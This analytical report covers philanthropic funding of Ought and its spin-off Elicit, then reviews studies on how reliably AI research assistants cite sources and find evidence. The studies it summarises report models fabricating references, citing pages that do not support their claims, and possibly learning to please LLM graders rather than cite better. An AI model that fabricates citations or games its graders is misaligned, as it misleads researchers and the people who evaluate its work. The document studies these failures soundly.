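The grant was for research relevant to AI alignment, not for literature search. Ought worked on "factored cognition", breaking a hard question into small pieces that people or AI systems can answer separately. To judge a long argument, for instance, one person might check a single step and another might check whether a quotation supports it, without either reading the whole argument. If this worked, people might be able to supervise an AI system much more capable than themselves by checking its reasoning piece by piece.

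Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* also reproduces the reasoning behind the earlier grants. Open Philanthropy made the first grant because it considered Ought's approach to AI safety important and neglected, and because it trusted the judgement of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who advised it and was excited by Ought's plans. It also thought Stuhlmüller would notice problems and adjust, and it saw some minor signs that Ought was well run. Daniel Dewey, the official in charge, expected to lean strongly towards renewal if the research looked impressive, and he considered other measures of success less important.

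Open Philanthropy gave another $1 million in November 2019 and $1,593,333 in January 2020. Ought included both grants in the $3.8 million of donations it announced that February (Ought, 2020). Christiano gave $900,000. His opinion was also one of Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for its first grant, so the two largest donors did not decide entirely independently.

The project then changed twice. Ought's *Updates* lists early reports on experiments in evaluating arguments one step at a time. Ought finished the experiments at the end of 2019. In 2020, it introduced Elicit as a tool for forecasters to build probability distributions and track their beliefs. During 2021, Elicit became an assistant for finding papers, asking questions about them and summarising them.

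The early alignment grants probably paid for part of this change. In the financial year ending in February 2020, Ought took in $4.7 million and spent $1.2 million, according to tax data published by ProPublica. The surplus would have covered about three more years of spending at that rate.

These are the main published grants and investments:

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
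| May 2018 | Ought | $525,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2019 | Ought | $1,000,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2020 | Ought | $1,593,333 | Open Philanthropy |
| Announced February 2020 | Ought | $1,190,559 | Christiano, Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and small donors |
| Second half of 2021 | Ought | $542,000 | Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| By July 2022 | Ought | $5,000,000 | Future Fund |
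| First half of 2023 | Ought | $358,000 | Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| September 2023 | Elicit | $9 million | Fifty Years and other investors |
| February 2025 | Elicit | $22 million | Spark Capital, Footwork and other investors |

Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is a major funder of AI safety work, and much of his funding goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Future Fund was the philanthropic arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. The grants in the table total about $10.2 million if Ought kept all of the Future Fund's money.

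About $5.9 million of that arrived after Elicit had started to become a literature tool, so philanthropists were knowingly funding a product as well as alignment research. The Future of Life Institute's *Ought, Inc* (2023) describes a $358,000 grant, presumably the last one in the table, to an organisation that was "building Elicit, a research assistant". It also mentions research in which Ought argued that people should supervise how AI systems reach their answers as well as the answers themselves.

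### The spin-off

To keep Elicit going, Ought experimented with requesting donations from researchers who used the tool, and it considered selling organisations a way to run Elicit on their own documents. In September 2023 it instead sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the interests of shareholders. Most of the staff moved to the new company.

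A board of three made the decision: Christiano, the AI researcher Owain Evans, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who later co-wrote Forethought's case for speeding up helpful AI applications. Ought (2023) said none of them had a conflict of interest in the new company and that they had an independent valuation and advice from non-profit lawyers. The board believed a company could raise more money for the mission than Ought. Ought kept an equity stake and expected to do very little for the next few years, though it may resume work if Elicit returns profits to its investors.

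The venture firm Fifty Years led Elicit's $9 million seed round, according to Data Phoenix's *Elicit becomes a public benefit corporation after raising $9M in seed funding*. At the time, Elicit reported over 200,000 monthly users, including some at Harvard, MIT, Genentech, Novartis and OpenAI. In February 2025, it raised another $22 million at a valuation of $100 million and reported over 400,000 monthly users. It doesn't appear to have announced a later round.

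By October 2026, Elicit was advertising that over 5 million researchers trusted it. All the user figures come from the company. According to the earlier ones, monthly use doubled in 17 months. The 5 million figure has no time period, so it may well include people who tried the tool once in 2023 and never came back, whom a monthly count would leave out. The rise from 400,000 to 5 million therefore can't be read as twelvefold growth.

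FutureHouse, the non-profit behind PaperQA2, similarly spun off a company, Edison Scientific, in 2025 to sell its research agents. So philanthropists who fund a non-profit in this field may eventually turn out to have seeded a company. That isn't necessarily bad, because if Ought's stake in Elicit becomes valuable, Ought could recover some of the grant money for its mission, perhaps several times over. At the 2025 valuation, each 1% of Elicit was worth $1 million on paper, but Ought did not say in its announcement how much it owned.

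### What the early grants can take credit for

Donors put about $10 million into an organisation whose main product, Elicit, then attracted $31 million from investors. The grants succeeded as a bet on a team, but it is harder to judge how much they sped up development beyond what would have happened without them.

As a rough upper limit, the grants brought this kind of tool forward by three or four years. That is the gap between Elicit becoming a literature tool in 2021 and OpenAI adding its deep-research agent to ChatGPT in February 2025, and it assumes that nobody else built anything similar in between. Other specialist companies did build literature tools in those years, so the true figure is smaller, perhaps much smaller. Investors were also eager to fund almost any plausible use of language models after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they would very likely have funded tools for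 scientific papers before long.

The models of 2021 were also far weaker than those of 2025, so users got less from the years of early access than they would from a lead of the same length today. If the early grants had a large effect, it was probably through what the team learned and chose to build.

In October 2023, Elicit said it contributed to AI safety in two ways, one of which was improving epistemics. It argued that a tool that helps people reason well could help alignment researchers directly, improve AI policy and coordination, and eventually help people act more wisely in general.

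This is plausible but difficult to check. We can't tell from the number of users or papers searched whether anyone made a better decision about AI. Helping a toxicologist find the right animal study is useful, and drug safety matters, but that is far from why Tallinn or the Future Fund paid. To credit the grants with improving decisions about AI, someone would need to find decisions that went differently because of Elicit, and the company's account gives no examples.

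The other contribution was process supervision, which means overseeing the individual steps of an AI system's reasoning as well as its final answer. Elicit hoped to build a product that would show users they could demand this and show other companies how to provide it. Those companies would then need support from the developers of the underlying models. Elicit hoped that systems built from small, checkable steps would eventually win out over large, opaque ones.

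Three years later the result is mixed. Stuhlmüller believes that the large developers still mostly grade final output. He told The Cognitive Revolution in 2026 that it was an open question how much of the solution would come from checking outputs better and how much from checking the process better. Anthropic's workflows feature, which he mentioned, is closer to Elicit's approach. But nothing in his remarks suggests that Anthropic got the idea from Elicit, and any company whose agents skip papers without telling the user has its own reasons to fix the problem.

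The clearest effect of the grants was to shape Elicit. Its practice of breaking a review into small steps and running each one on every paper follows directly from Ought's research, which the company would build on, according to the 2023 account. A start-up founded in 2023 to sell literature search might have only added a chat window to a paper database. Philanthropy paid for several years of work on a question that had no obvious customer, and customers later wanted the result.

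A funder today can't repeat this by giving money to Elicit. In 2020, $1 million could pay for about ten months of all of Ought's work. In 2025, it would have added less than 5% to one round of investment, and investors might well have supplied it anyway. The history may suggest looking for work that a grantmaker could reasonably call both important and neglected, as one could with factored cognition in 2018.

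### Where the paying customers are

When Elicit announced its 2025 funding round, it made an argument that a safety-motivated funder could have made. It wrote that AI might reshape the global economy as early as 2027, and that institutions lacked the tools to gather evidence and make decisions through the transition. Elicit planned to use the money to expand beyond academic research into organisations of all kinds. The customers it named were MicroGenDX, which uses Elicit to find and analyse studies in its field, and VDI/VDE, a consulting firm that advises governments and private companies.

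Since then the strongest demand has come from medicine. Elicit's customers in 2026 included seven of the 20 largest life-sciences companies, according to Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution. Jungwon Byun, Elicit's other founder, said the largest group of users was academics and other individuals who wanted a quick but well-cited answer, and that fewer people wanted a full systematic review. She said Elicit was also seeing "a lot of pull" from drug companies.

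Her examples show why these companies pay. A biologist looking for a new drug may need to compare thousands of genes as possible targets. Elicit can apply the same reasoning to each one and rank them in a kind of tournament. After large clinical trials, a commercial team has to decide which patients a drug is for and convince regulators and insurers that it is better than the alternatives. An unsupported claim at that stage could be very expensive, while a software subscription costs little compared with developing a drug.

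Byun also said that for lighter uses, Elicit was mostly trying to match other tools, and that its real advantage was trustworthy work at a large scale. That is a sensible strategy for a small company competing with OpenAI and Google. It also gives Elicit a reason to focus on customers who have thousands of items to process and a lot of money that depends on the answer.

Elicit's recent output only partly fits this description. The company listed eight releases between the end of June and the end of September 2026. Two were biomedical evaluations: the BioASQ search comparison and BioDecisionBench, Elicit's own test of decisions in drug development. The other six were features useful in almost any subject, including a research agent, a shared library, and "routines" that look for new evidence and update earlier work. So paying customers seem to have more influence over what Elicit measures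 than over what it builds. The choice of tests still matters, because a company that tests its search only on biomedical questions will not notice if the search gets worse at finding papers on AI alignment.

### Fields without paying customers

A small field can still be attractive to a company if serving it better would bring in enough extra revenue. Suppose 500 researchers work on a subject and a subscription costs $500 a year. If all of them subscribed, they would bring in $250,000 a year, perhaps enough for one engineer. But if 200 already subscribe and would stay anyway, and a better index of their field would attract 100 more, the improvement is worth only $50,000 a year to the company. It would lose money by spending $200,000 a year on the index, even if the researchers would benefit by far more than that.

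These numbers are invented, but AI safety is similar in some ways. Many of its organisations depend on grants. In the 2023 round that gave Ought $358,000, the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed grants from $22,000 to $3.2 million, many of them for work on AI safety. An organisation funded by grants of this size can afford ordinary subscriptions, but it can't offer a software company a contract that would change what the company builds.

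The large AI developers are an important exception, because they employ alignment researchers and have the money to build their own research tools. But a tool built inside one company may never reach independent researchers or civil servants. The developers may also not want to help outsiders find all the evidence against their products.

Elicit's status as a public benefit corporation helps a little, because its directors can serve an unprofitable field for the sake of the company's mission, which they still discuss publicly. But they are not obliged to serve such a field, and investors who put in $31 million will expect most of the effort to go into profitable work.

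The best counterargument is that tools for different subjects share most of their parts, so alignment researchers get most of the benefit of medical demand without paying for it. When drug companies pay Elicit to apply one procedure reliably to 10,000 documents, the same software also works on documents about language models. General AI companies add to this benefit because they want their agents to work on every subject.

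Alignment research may be particularly well placed to benefit from these tools. It borrows much of its vocabulary from machine learning, and many of its papers are free to read online. The engineers who build the tools know the subject better than they know a field like medieval history, so they are likely to try a new model on questions about AI and notice when the answers are bad.

This argument is right about most of the software but much weaker for the material the software works on. A drug company has little reason to pay for an index of alignment forum posts, or to pay experts to record which alignment experiments are trustworthy. General improvements to the software make such material more useful, but someone else has to pay to collect it first.

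## Do the cited sources support what the reports say?

Everyone who uses a literature-review assistant depends on its citations, so bad citations should be the fault the market is most likely to fix without outside money. How much progress it has made depends on the type of error. Suppose a report says a drug cut deaths by 30% and cites a trial. The cited paper might not exist, it might be about a different drug, or it might be the right trial but report a reduction of 13%. A reader can usually catch the first error by clicking the link and the second by skimming the abstract, but has to read the trial itself to catch the third.

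### Links that lead nowhere

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether the web pages that AI systems cite exist. The researchers took 53,090 web addresses from answers AI systems had already written for *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a set of 100 research tasks at PhD level. Only about 23,000 of these addresses came from the ten systems they analysed in detail. When a page didn't open, they looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. They counted the page as real but since removed if they found a copy, and as fabricated if they didn't.

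Between 3% and 13% of each system's addresses were fabricated, and between 5% and 18% were dead, including the fabricated ones. The two deep-research agents fabricated 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight search-augmented models, which are ordinary chatbot models with web search.

But the 10.7% average mostly reflects Google's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supplied nearly three-quarters of the links and fabricated 13.3% of its web addresses. OpenAI's agent fabricated 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight search-augmented models. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may let its agent cite only pages it has visited, though they couldn't check this from outside.

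They also collected 168,021 links from three newer models' answers to 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. About 8% of the links were dead, with rates ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Rates for individual models varied more across fields. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 4.0% dead links in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare. Dead links include real pages that have disappeared, so these figures don't show how much fabrication varies by field.

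Rao and colleagues describe their fabrication rates as lower bounds, but the rates could also be too high. The archive is incomplete, so the method counts a real page as fabricated if it moved before anyone archived it, as they acknowledge in a footnote. They also left out pages that blocked their software. This could hide some fabrication, but when they opened a sample of these pages in a real browser, nearly all were live.

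Whatever the exact rate, this fault is easy to fix. Rao and colleagues released urlhealth, a free 83-line program that runs the same check, and let three models use it while answering 435 of the expert questions. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program couldn't classify another 10–20% of addresses, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. It also labelled 1.8% of GPT-5.1's addresses as likely fabricated, and the 0.6% evidently excludes these. The model also has to act on the results. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, kept proposing addresses the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still bad.

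A link checker also misses an invented paper cited with a real paper's address. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write literature reviews on three mental disorders and found that 35 of its 176 references were fabricated. GPT-4o gave a DOI (a paper's permanent identifier) for 33 of the fabricated references, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. Comparing the title in the reference with the title on the linked page would catch most such cases and isn't much harder than checking the link. The fabrication rate was 6% for major depression but 28–29% for the two less-studied disorders.

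### Fabricated references in published papers

Some fabricated references get past authors, reviewers and editors. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in bibliographic databases. A few titles always fail to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so they measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its pre-ChatGPT level. By August 2025, the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in law and the social sciences. Assuming the trend continued to December, they estimated 146,932 fabricated references in four archives for 2025.

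Most affected papers contained only a few fabricated references, scattered among real ones, which makes them hard to spot. The usual checks catch few of them. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the fabricated references in papers submitted to arXiv, the main preprint server for physics and computer science, get past its moderators. When biology preprints with fabricated references later appeared in journals, 85.3% of those references remained in the published versions.

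Topaz and colleagues found far fewer fabricated references, 4,046 in about 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026, as *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports in its summary of their work in *The Lancet*. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. The difference in method probably explains much of the gap. Topaz and colleagues identified fabricated references one by one, which will miss doubtful cases, whereas Zhao and colleagues relied on a rise in unmatched titles, which may partly reflect other changes since 2022. The total is therefore very uncertain, but both audits show rapid growth. Topaz and colleagues found a fabricated reference in one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

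Even computing specialists publish papers with fabricated references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) reports that GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection, found 100 fabricated references in 53 of the 4,841 papers it scanned from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that the count at one computing-education conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

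None of these audits identifies the software that produced the references. Zhao and colleagues note that the steepest rise began in mid-2024 and suggest that AI search and research assistants may have contributed. But a chatbot writing from memory would also fabricate references, and a well-built assistant shouldn't, since OpenScholar's 8B version cited no nonexistent papers. Careless use is part of the problem. Rao and colleagues cite a survey of researchers in which 87% said they always verified AI-generated citations, yet 42% admitted copying reference entries without checking them. A funder who wanted fewer fabricated references in journals would probably achieve more by getting journals to check references automatically than by improving the best assistants.

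### Working links, unsupported claims

A link that works may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, ran 14 models as deep-research agents on queries from DeepResearch Bench and another benchmark. Their software split each report into sentences, matched each sentence with its citations and fetched the cited pages. It then checked whether the page opened, and a language model judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the facts in it. These are the results for seven of the 14:

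| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For all 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the linked pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. The three open models mostly failed at an earlier step, producing a report with valid citations for only 17–40% of queries.

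Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2, although Claude Sonnet improved by 7 points between versions. These models now have successors, so the scores may be out of date, but they give little reason to assume that each new model will support its claims better than the last.

Several choices in the method probably lowered the support scores. When the judge was uncertain about a claim, it counted the claim as unsupported. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, some of which may have had nothing to do with that source. It also tested each source separately, so a sentence that combined findings from two papers could fail against both. For the relevance check, the judge read only the first 5,000 characters of a page, or about 800 words. Onweller and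 colleagues mention no such limit for the support check, but if there was one, the judge would have missed any result that appeared after the cutoff.

They don't name the judge either. They reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand but don't report how often they agreed. They work at PwC, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, so they have no obvious stake in which model does best, though they might benefit from showing that the tools need supervision. The sample may also be smaller than the 130 queries the paper reports. Every model's success rate (83.3%, 93.3%, 96.7% and so on) matches a whole number of successes out of 30, and several of those rates are impossible with 130 queries.

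The exact percentages and the ranking of models with similar scores therefore deserve little weight. But the judge would have to be very inaccurate for its errors to explain the whole gap between relevance and support.

### Does more searching make it worse?

Onweller and colleagues also gave two models different limits on tool calls, the individual actions, such as web searches, that an agent takes while it works. The share of claims that the sources supported fell as the limit rose:

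| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper calls this an average fall of about 42%, but that figure is in percentage points (62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude). In relative terms, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by nearly four-fifths and Claude's by just over a quarter. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout.

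Onweller and colleagues think that models confuse facts when they have to combine more sources. If so, this is a problem for systematic reviews, which need an assistant to read widely and report accurately. But the test doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that a report from 100 tool calls probably makes many more claims than a report from two, including obscure and specific ones that are harder to get right.

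The longer report may still be more useful, because it can contain more supported claims. Suppose the short report makes 15 claims and its sources support 79% of them, while the long one makes 100 claims and its sources support 37%. The short report has about 12 supported claims and 3 unsupported ones, and the long report has 37 and 63. Someone who checks every claim might prefer the long report, but nobody should rely on it without checking.

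The evidence for the fall is also thin. The paper doesn't give the number of queries or citations in this test, and the starting figure of 78.6% could come from as few as 14 claims. Most of GPT-5.4's decline happened between 2 and 10 calls and between 100 and 150, with little change in between, which looks more like noise or a change in the kind of report than a steady overload. Claude's gentler decline fits overload better, but two models are too few to establish a rule.

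### Why published scores differ so much

Other tests give quite different numbers. Rao and colleagues report that systems score 78–94% on DeepResearch Bench's own measure of citation accuracy. Onweller and colleagues got 39–77%, even though they took some of their queries from the same benchmark. On *DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.

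DRACO marks reports on accuracy, depth, presentation and citation quality, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the citations support their claims. Its 100 tasks come from real requests to Perplexity's deep-research agent, and each has its own marking scheme, grounded in expert judgement. A report could presumably lose marks for leaving out a source that the experts wanted, even if all its citations were accurate. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Deep Research Race Has a New Leaderboard*, Perplexity helped to make the test with a professor at Harvard Business School, so one of the competitors in this market influenced how reports are scored.

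DeepResearch Bench measures whether sources support claims, but it assumes the cited pages can be opened. If a system fabricates some of its links, the system's score will be too high. This can't fully explain why the benchmark's results differ from those of Onweller and colleagues, who found few dead links.

Much of the remaining difference could come from how judges score partial support. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three open models from 2026 on unsolved biomedical questions and checked 4,649 citations to papers that exist. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in 15.9% (10.6% according to a second judge). The same citations score 84% if partial support counts as a success, which is within the range for DeepResearch Bench, and 37% if it counts as a failure, which is just below the bottom of Onweller and colleagues'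 range. Nobody has shown that scoring rules explain the difference between those two tests.

When a paper only partly supports a sentence, the error can be anywhere from harmless to serious. The paper might support everything except a date, or it might report an effect in mice that the sentence extends to people. A user can learn very little from a percentage that counts both cases the same way.

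Some tests also overlook claims that have no citation, because they check only the citations a report contains. *DREAM* (2026) scored Smolagents, an open-source agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, at 58 out of 100 for factual accuracy and 76 for covering the key information. The agent scored only 5 for citation integrity because it rarely attached its claims to sources.

### Which step causes the errors?

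Hirsch and colleagues used the logs of three open-source research systems to trace where errors in the finished reports came from. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the orchestrator, which assembles the report, introduced 84.7% of them. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator introduced 52.6%, and the agent that writes the chapters introduced the rest. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, the orchestrator introduced all of them.

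The earlier agents aren't reliable either. AI-Q's researcher, which writes the notes, made mistakes in 71% of the sentences tested, compared with 31% for its orchestrator. Many of the researcher's faulty sentences never reach the report. The tracing method also works backward from the finished report and stops at the first agent it finds at fault. If the researcher misread a source and the orchestrator then dropped the citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

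The kind of error matters more than which agent made it. In AI-Q, about 31% of the errors in finished reports were claims that went beyond the material the agent had received. In most of the others, the agent left out a citation, gave only some of the citations the claim needed, or relied on notes that had none. Those claims may well be true, and somebody could recover their sources from the logs. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were fabrications, often a precise statistic attributed to a source that doesn't contain it. The smaller model probably explains the difference, though Hirsch and colleagues didn't test the same system with different models.

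They tested two simple changes to reduce AI-Q's errors. Adding a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions that told it not to use information without citations raised the share of claims with adequate support from 64.5% to 69.6%. Replacing the researcher's notes with excerpts from the sources raised that share to 69.7%, and raised the share of citations that were accurate from 87.6% to 94.1%. The standard errors on the share of supported claims are three to four points, so the gains in that share are uncertain. Neither change reduced the quality of the reports.

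### Specialist tools do better

Systems designed for scientific papers support their claims much more often. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, compared several systems on the literature questions in *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests from Ai2:

| System | Citations that support their claim | Claims with full support |
|---|---|---|
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 92.4% | 81.2% |
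| DeepRubric-8B | 91.5% | 72.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 77.4% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5 with search | 67.8% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-8B with search | 53.7% | 40.3% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 47.3% | 37.6% |

Ai2 ScholarQA follows a fixed sequence of steps and uses Claude Sonnet to write. It leads OpenAI's agent by 38 points on fully supported claims but by only 15 points on citation accuracy, which suggests that general agents leave many claims without adequate references.

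Ai2 built both the test and the winning system, so some of the lead may come from designing one with the other in mind. Under AstaBench's instructions, the judge compares each claim with quotations from the source, but accepts a reference that has only a title if the title looks relevant. This should inflate the citation accuracy of a system that supplies no quotations. It may also make it harder for that system to earn credit for full support, because the judge is supposed to base that credit on the quotations.

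The evidence on commercial specialist tools is weaker. Rao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Aljamaan and colleagues that scored medical chatbots for fabricated references. ChatGPT-3.5 and Bing received the worst possible score and Elicit the best. This is encouraging evidence that Elicit's references exist, but it doesn't show whether they support what Elicit writes.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a model to cite better, in a project that cost about $1,700 in total. They began with Qwen3-8B, a small open model that performed poorly on the same test, and rewarded it for good reports, with 20% of the reward depending on the quality of its citations. The share of citations that support their claim rose from 53.7% to 91.5%, and the share of claims with full support rose from 40.3% to 72.2%. One language model supplied the rewards and another graded the test, so the trained model may partly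 have learned to score well with such graders rather than to cite better. The improvement is still large, and any big developer could easily afford the same training.

### Do developers have a reason to fix this?

AI companies have good reasons to fix dead links and fabricated papers. Users can spot them with one click, lawyers and academics have embarrassed themselves by citing them, and software can find most of them without judging what a paper means. Missing citations are also fairly easy to fix, through better instructions, training or a design that keeps each excerpt attached to its source. Anthropic already sells developers a feature that links each citation to the exact passage in a document. A philanthropist could therefore do little to speed up these fixes.

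Claims that go slightly further than their source are likely to remain a problem for longer. In 2023, Liu and colleagues (cited by Rao and colleagues) found that citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences from four AI search engines. The methods differ too much to compare this figure directly with the 39–77% that Onweller and colleagues found three years later, but the problem clearly hasn't gone away. Developers can't fix it with a simple rule, because a person or model has to read the source and judge whether the report changed, for example, "associated with" to "causes".

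An accurate citation may not show where a claim came from. Wallat and colleagues, cited by Rao and colleagues, found that in up to 57% of citations in retrieval-augmented answers, the model had written the claim from memory and then attached a document that seemed to match. OpenScholar's last step could lead to the same problem, because it looks for a passage to support a sentence it has already written. The reader may not mind if the passage supports the sentence, but an assistant that writes first and looks for support afterwards is less likely to notice contrary evidence. A source that supports a claim may also be a weak or retracted study.

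Commercial pressure to make sure that sources support a report's claims varies by customer. Drug companies will pay for accuracy, and makers of specialist tools can use it to distinguish their products from chatbots. Someone who wants a quick answer will rarely open the sources, and may be more impressed by a long report with 100 working links than by a short, accurate one. Training models to support their claims better seems cheap, so the large developers may do it anyway, especially if benchmarks keep measuring it.

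A company that raised its support rate from 60% to 80% would currently struggle to prove it to customers. Nearly all published support scores come from language-model judges, and the judge that Hirsch and colleagues used agreed with human annotators on only 76% of 50 sentences. Buyers would need independent audits in which people check a large sample of claims from current products against their sources. Without such audits, a company may benefit as much commercially from adding citations as from making its existing ones accurate.

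## How complete and how fast are AI-assisted reviews?

A report whose citations are all accurate can still leave out half of the evidence. Medicine is the best place to measure how often this happens, because researchers can give a tool the question from a finished systematic review and count how many of the review's studies it finds.

### Starting from a question

Lau and Golder (2025) tested Elicit against four recent health reviews in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*. In February and March 2025, they entered each review's question into Elicit's paid Pro version, which selected the 500 papers it ranked most relevant and proposed inclusion criteria. They edited the criteria to match the original review's, and Elicit scored each paper against them. When Elicit included a paper that the original review lacked, they asked the review's authors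 whether it should have been there.

| Review | Relevant studies known | Found by Elicit | Found by the original review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping in young people | 58 | 16 (27.6%) | 56 (96.6%) |
| Cost-effectiveness of physical activity schemes | 51 | 13 (25.5%) | 50 (98.0%) |
| Vasodilators in fertility treatment | 52 | 36 (69.2%) | 48 (92.3%) |
| Breast reconstruction | 45 | 16 (35.6%) | 41 (91.1%) |

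Elicit's average recall (the share of relevant studies found) was 39.5%, below the 90% that Lau and Golder consider the minimum for a systematic review. Elicit did best on the fertility review, perhaps because drug trials have clear-cut criteria, and worst on the two public health reviews, whose criteria required more judgement.

It is unclear which model produced these results. Lau and Golder name GPT-3, but they cite a 2023 product review, and Elicit may well have been using a newer model by 2025. They also ran their searches just before Elicit began rebuilding its product around an agent, so the percentages describe an outdated version.

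Elicit also found 11 eligible studies that the human reviewers had missed. Four were fertility trials that neither MEDLINE nor Embase, two of the main medical databases, had indexed. So the answer key is itself incomplete, and there is a way to estimate by how much. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two separate catches. Here the reviewers caught 195 studies, Elicit caught 81, and 70 were in both catches, which gives

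estimated total = 195 × 81 ÷ 70 ≈ 226

That is about 20 more than the 206 found so far. If the estimate is right, the human reviewers' recall was 86%, not the 94.5% that Lau and Golder report, and Elicit's was 36%. The method assumes that the two searches miss studies independently. Both probably find prominent papers more easily than obscure ones, in which case the true total is higher than the estimate.

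Elicit's search was no more selective than a human one, and its advantage was that software did the first round of screening. Lau and Golder were impressed that its precision (the share of papers found that are relevant) averaged 41.8%, against 7.55% for the original reviews. But Elicit's figure counts only the papers that passed its screening, while the reviews' figure counts every record that people had to screen. Before screening, about 115 of the 2,000 papers that Elicit retrieved were relevant, or roughly 6%.

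Other tests of AI search also found low recall. In April 2023, Bernard and colleagues, cited by Lau and Golder, put one review's question to Elicit. It found 3 of the review's 17 studies, plus three eligible studies that the review had missed. A wider evidence review from the US National Academies, with searches up to October 2025, covers 18 studies that compared 22 AI search tools with human search strategies. Median recall was 17% and median precision was 7%. Recall ranged from 0% to 97%, so the median is a poor guide to any particular product, and the cut-off date excludes everything released in the past year.

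More recent work hasn't overturned this finding. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a scoping review from October 2026, concludes that language models can write the syntax for a database search but can't yet retrieve or screen studies alone reliably enough for systematic reviews. It cites only one evaluation for this claim, so it adds little new evidence.

### Where the missing studies went

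Lau and Golder's counts also show where Elicit lost the studies, which matters to anyone deciding what to pay for. Of the 195 studies in the original reviews, 180 were in Semantic Scholar, the index that Elicit searched. The search put 104 of those 180 among its top 500 papers, and screening kept 70 of the 104:

195 × 0.92 × 0.58 × 0.67 ≈ 70

A complete index would have helped little, because most of the missing studies were available to Elicit, which ranked them too low. The limit of 500 papers was probably part of the problem for two of the reviews, since people had screened 4,868 records for one and 6,308 for the other. Elicit now advertises that it can screen up to 40,000 records, which should help with reviews like those two. But the limit doesn't explain the vaping and fertility results. The human searches for those reviews returned only 381 and 347 records, and Elicit missed 43 of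 their studies even though it was allowed 500 papers.

Screening excluded a third of the relevant papers that reached it, far more than the 5% in the invented example of compounding losses. Elicit rejected some because it could not determine whether they met a criterion, such as the participants' age range. It also accepted nine papers from before 2015 despite an explicit rule against them. One paper appeared twice in the results, and Elicit excluded the copy it scored 4.1 but included the copy it scored 4.8.

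Elicit reports much better results for its own screening, which it says keeps 97% of relevant papers when it reads abstracts and 99.5% when it reads full texts. The product may have improved a great deal since Lau and Golder's test, their reviews may have been unusually hard to screen, or Elicit may have had the usual advantage of a company testing its own product. Separating these explanations would take an independent test of the current version.

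### Starting from a list

The strongest results for automation come from otto-SR, a system led by Christian Cao, a medical student at the University of Toronto. It used two OpenAI models from early 2025, GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini-high for extracting data. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao and colleagues (2025) reported that otto-SR took two days to reproduce and update a whole issue of 12 reviews from Cochrane, the international organisation that publishes the best-known systematic reviews in medicine.

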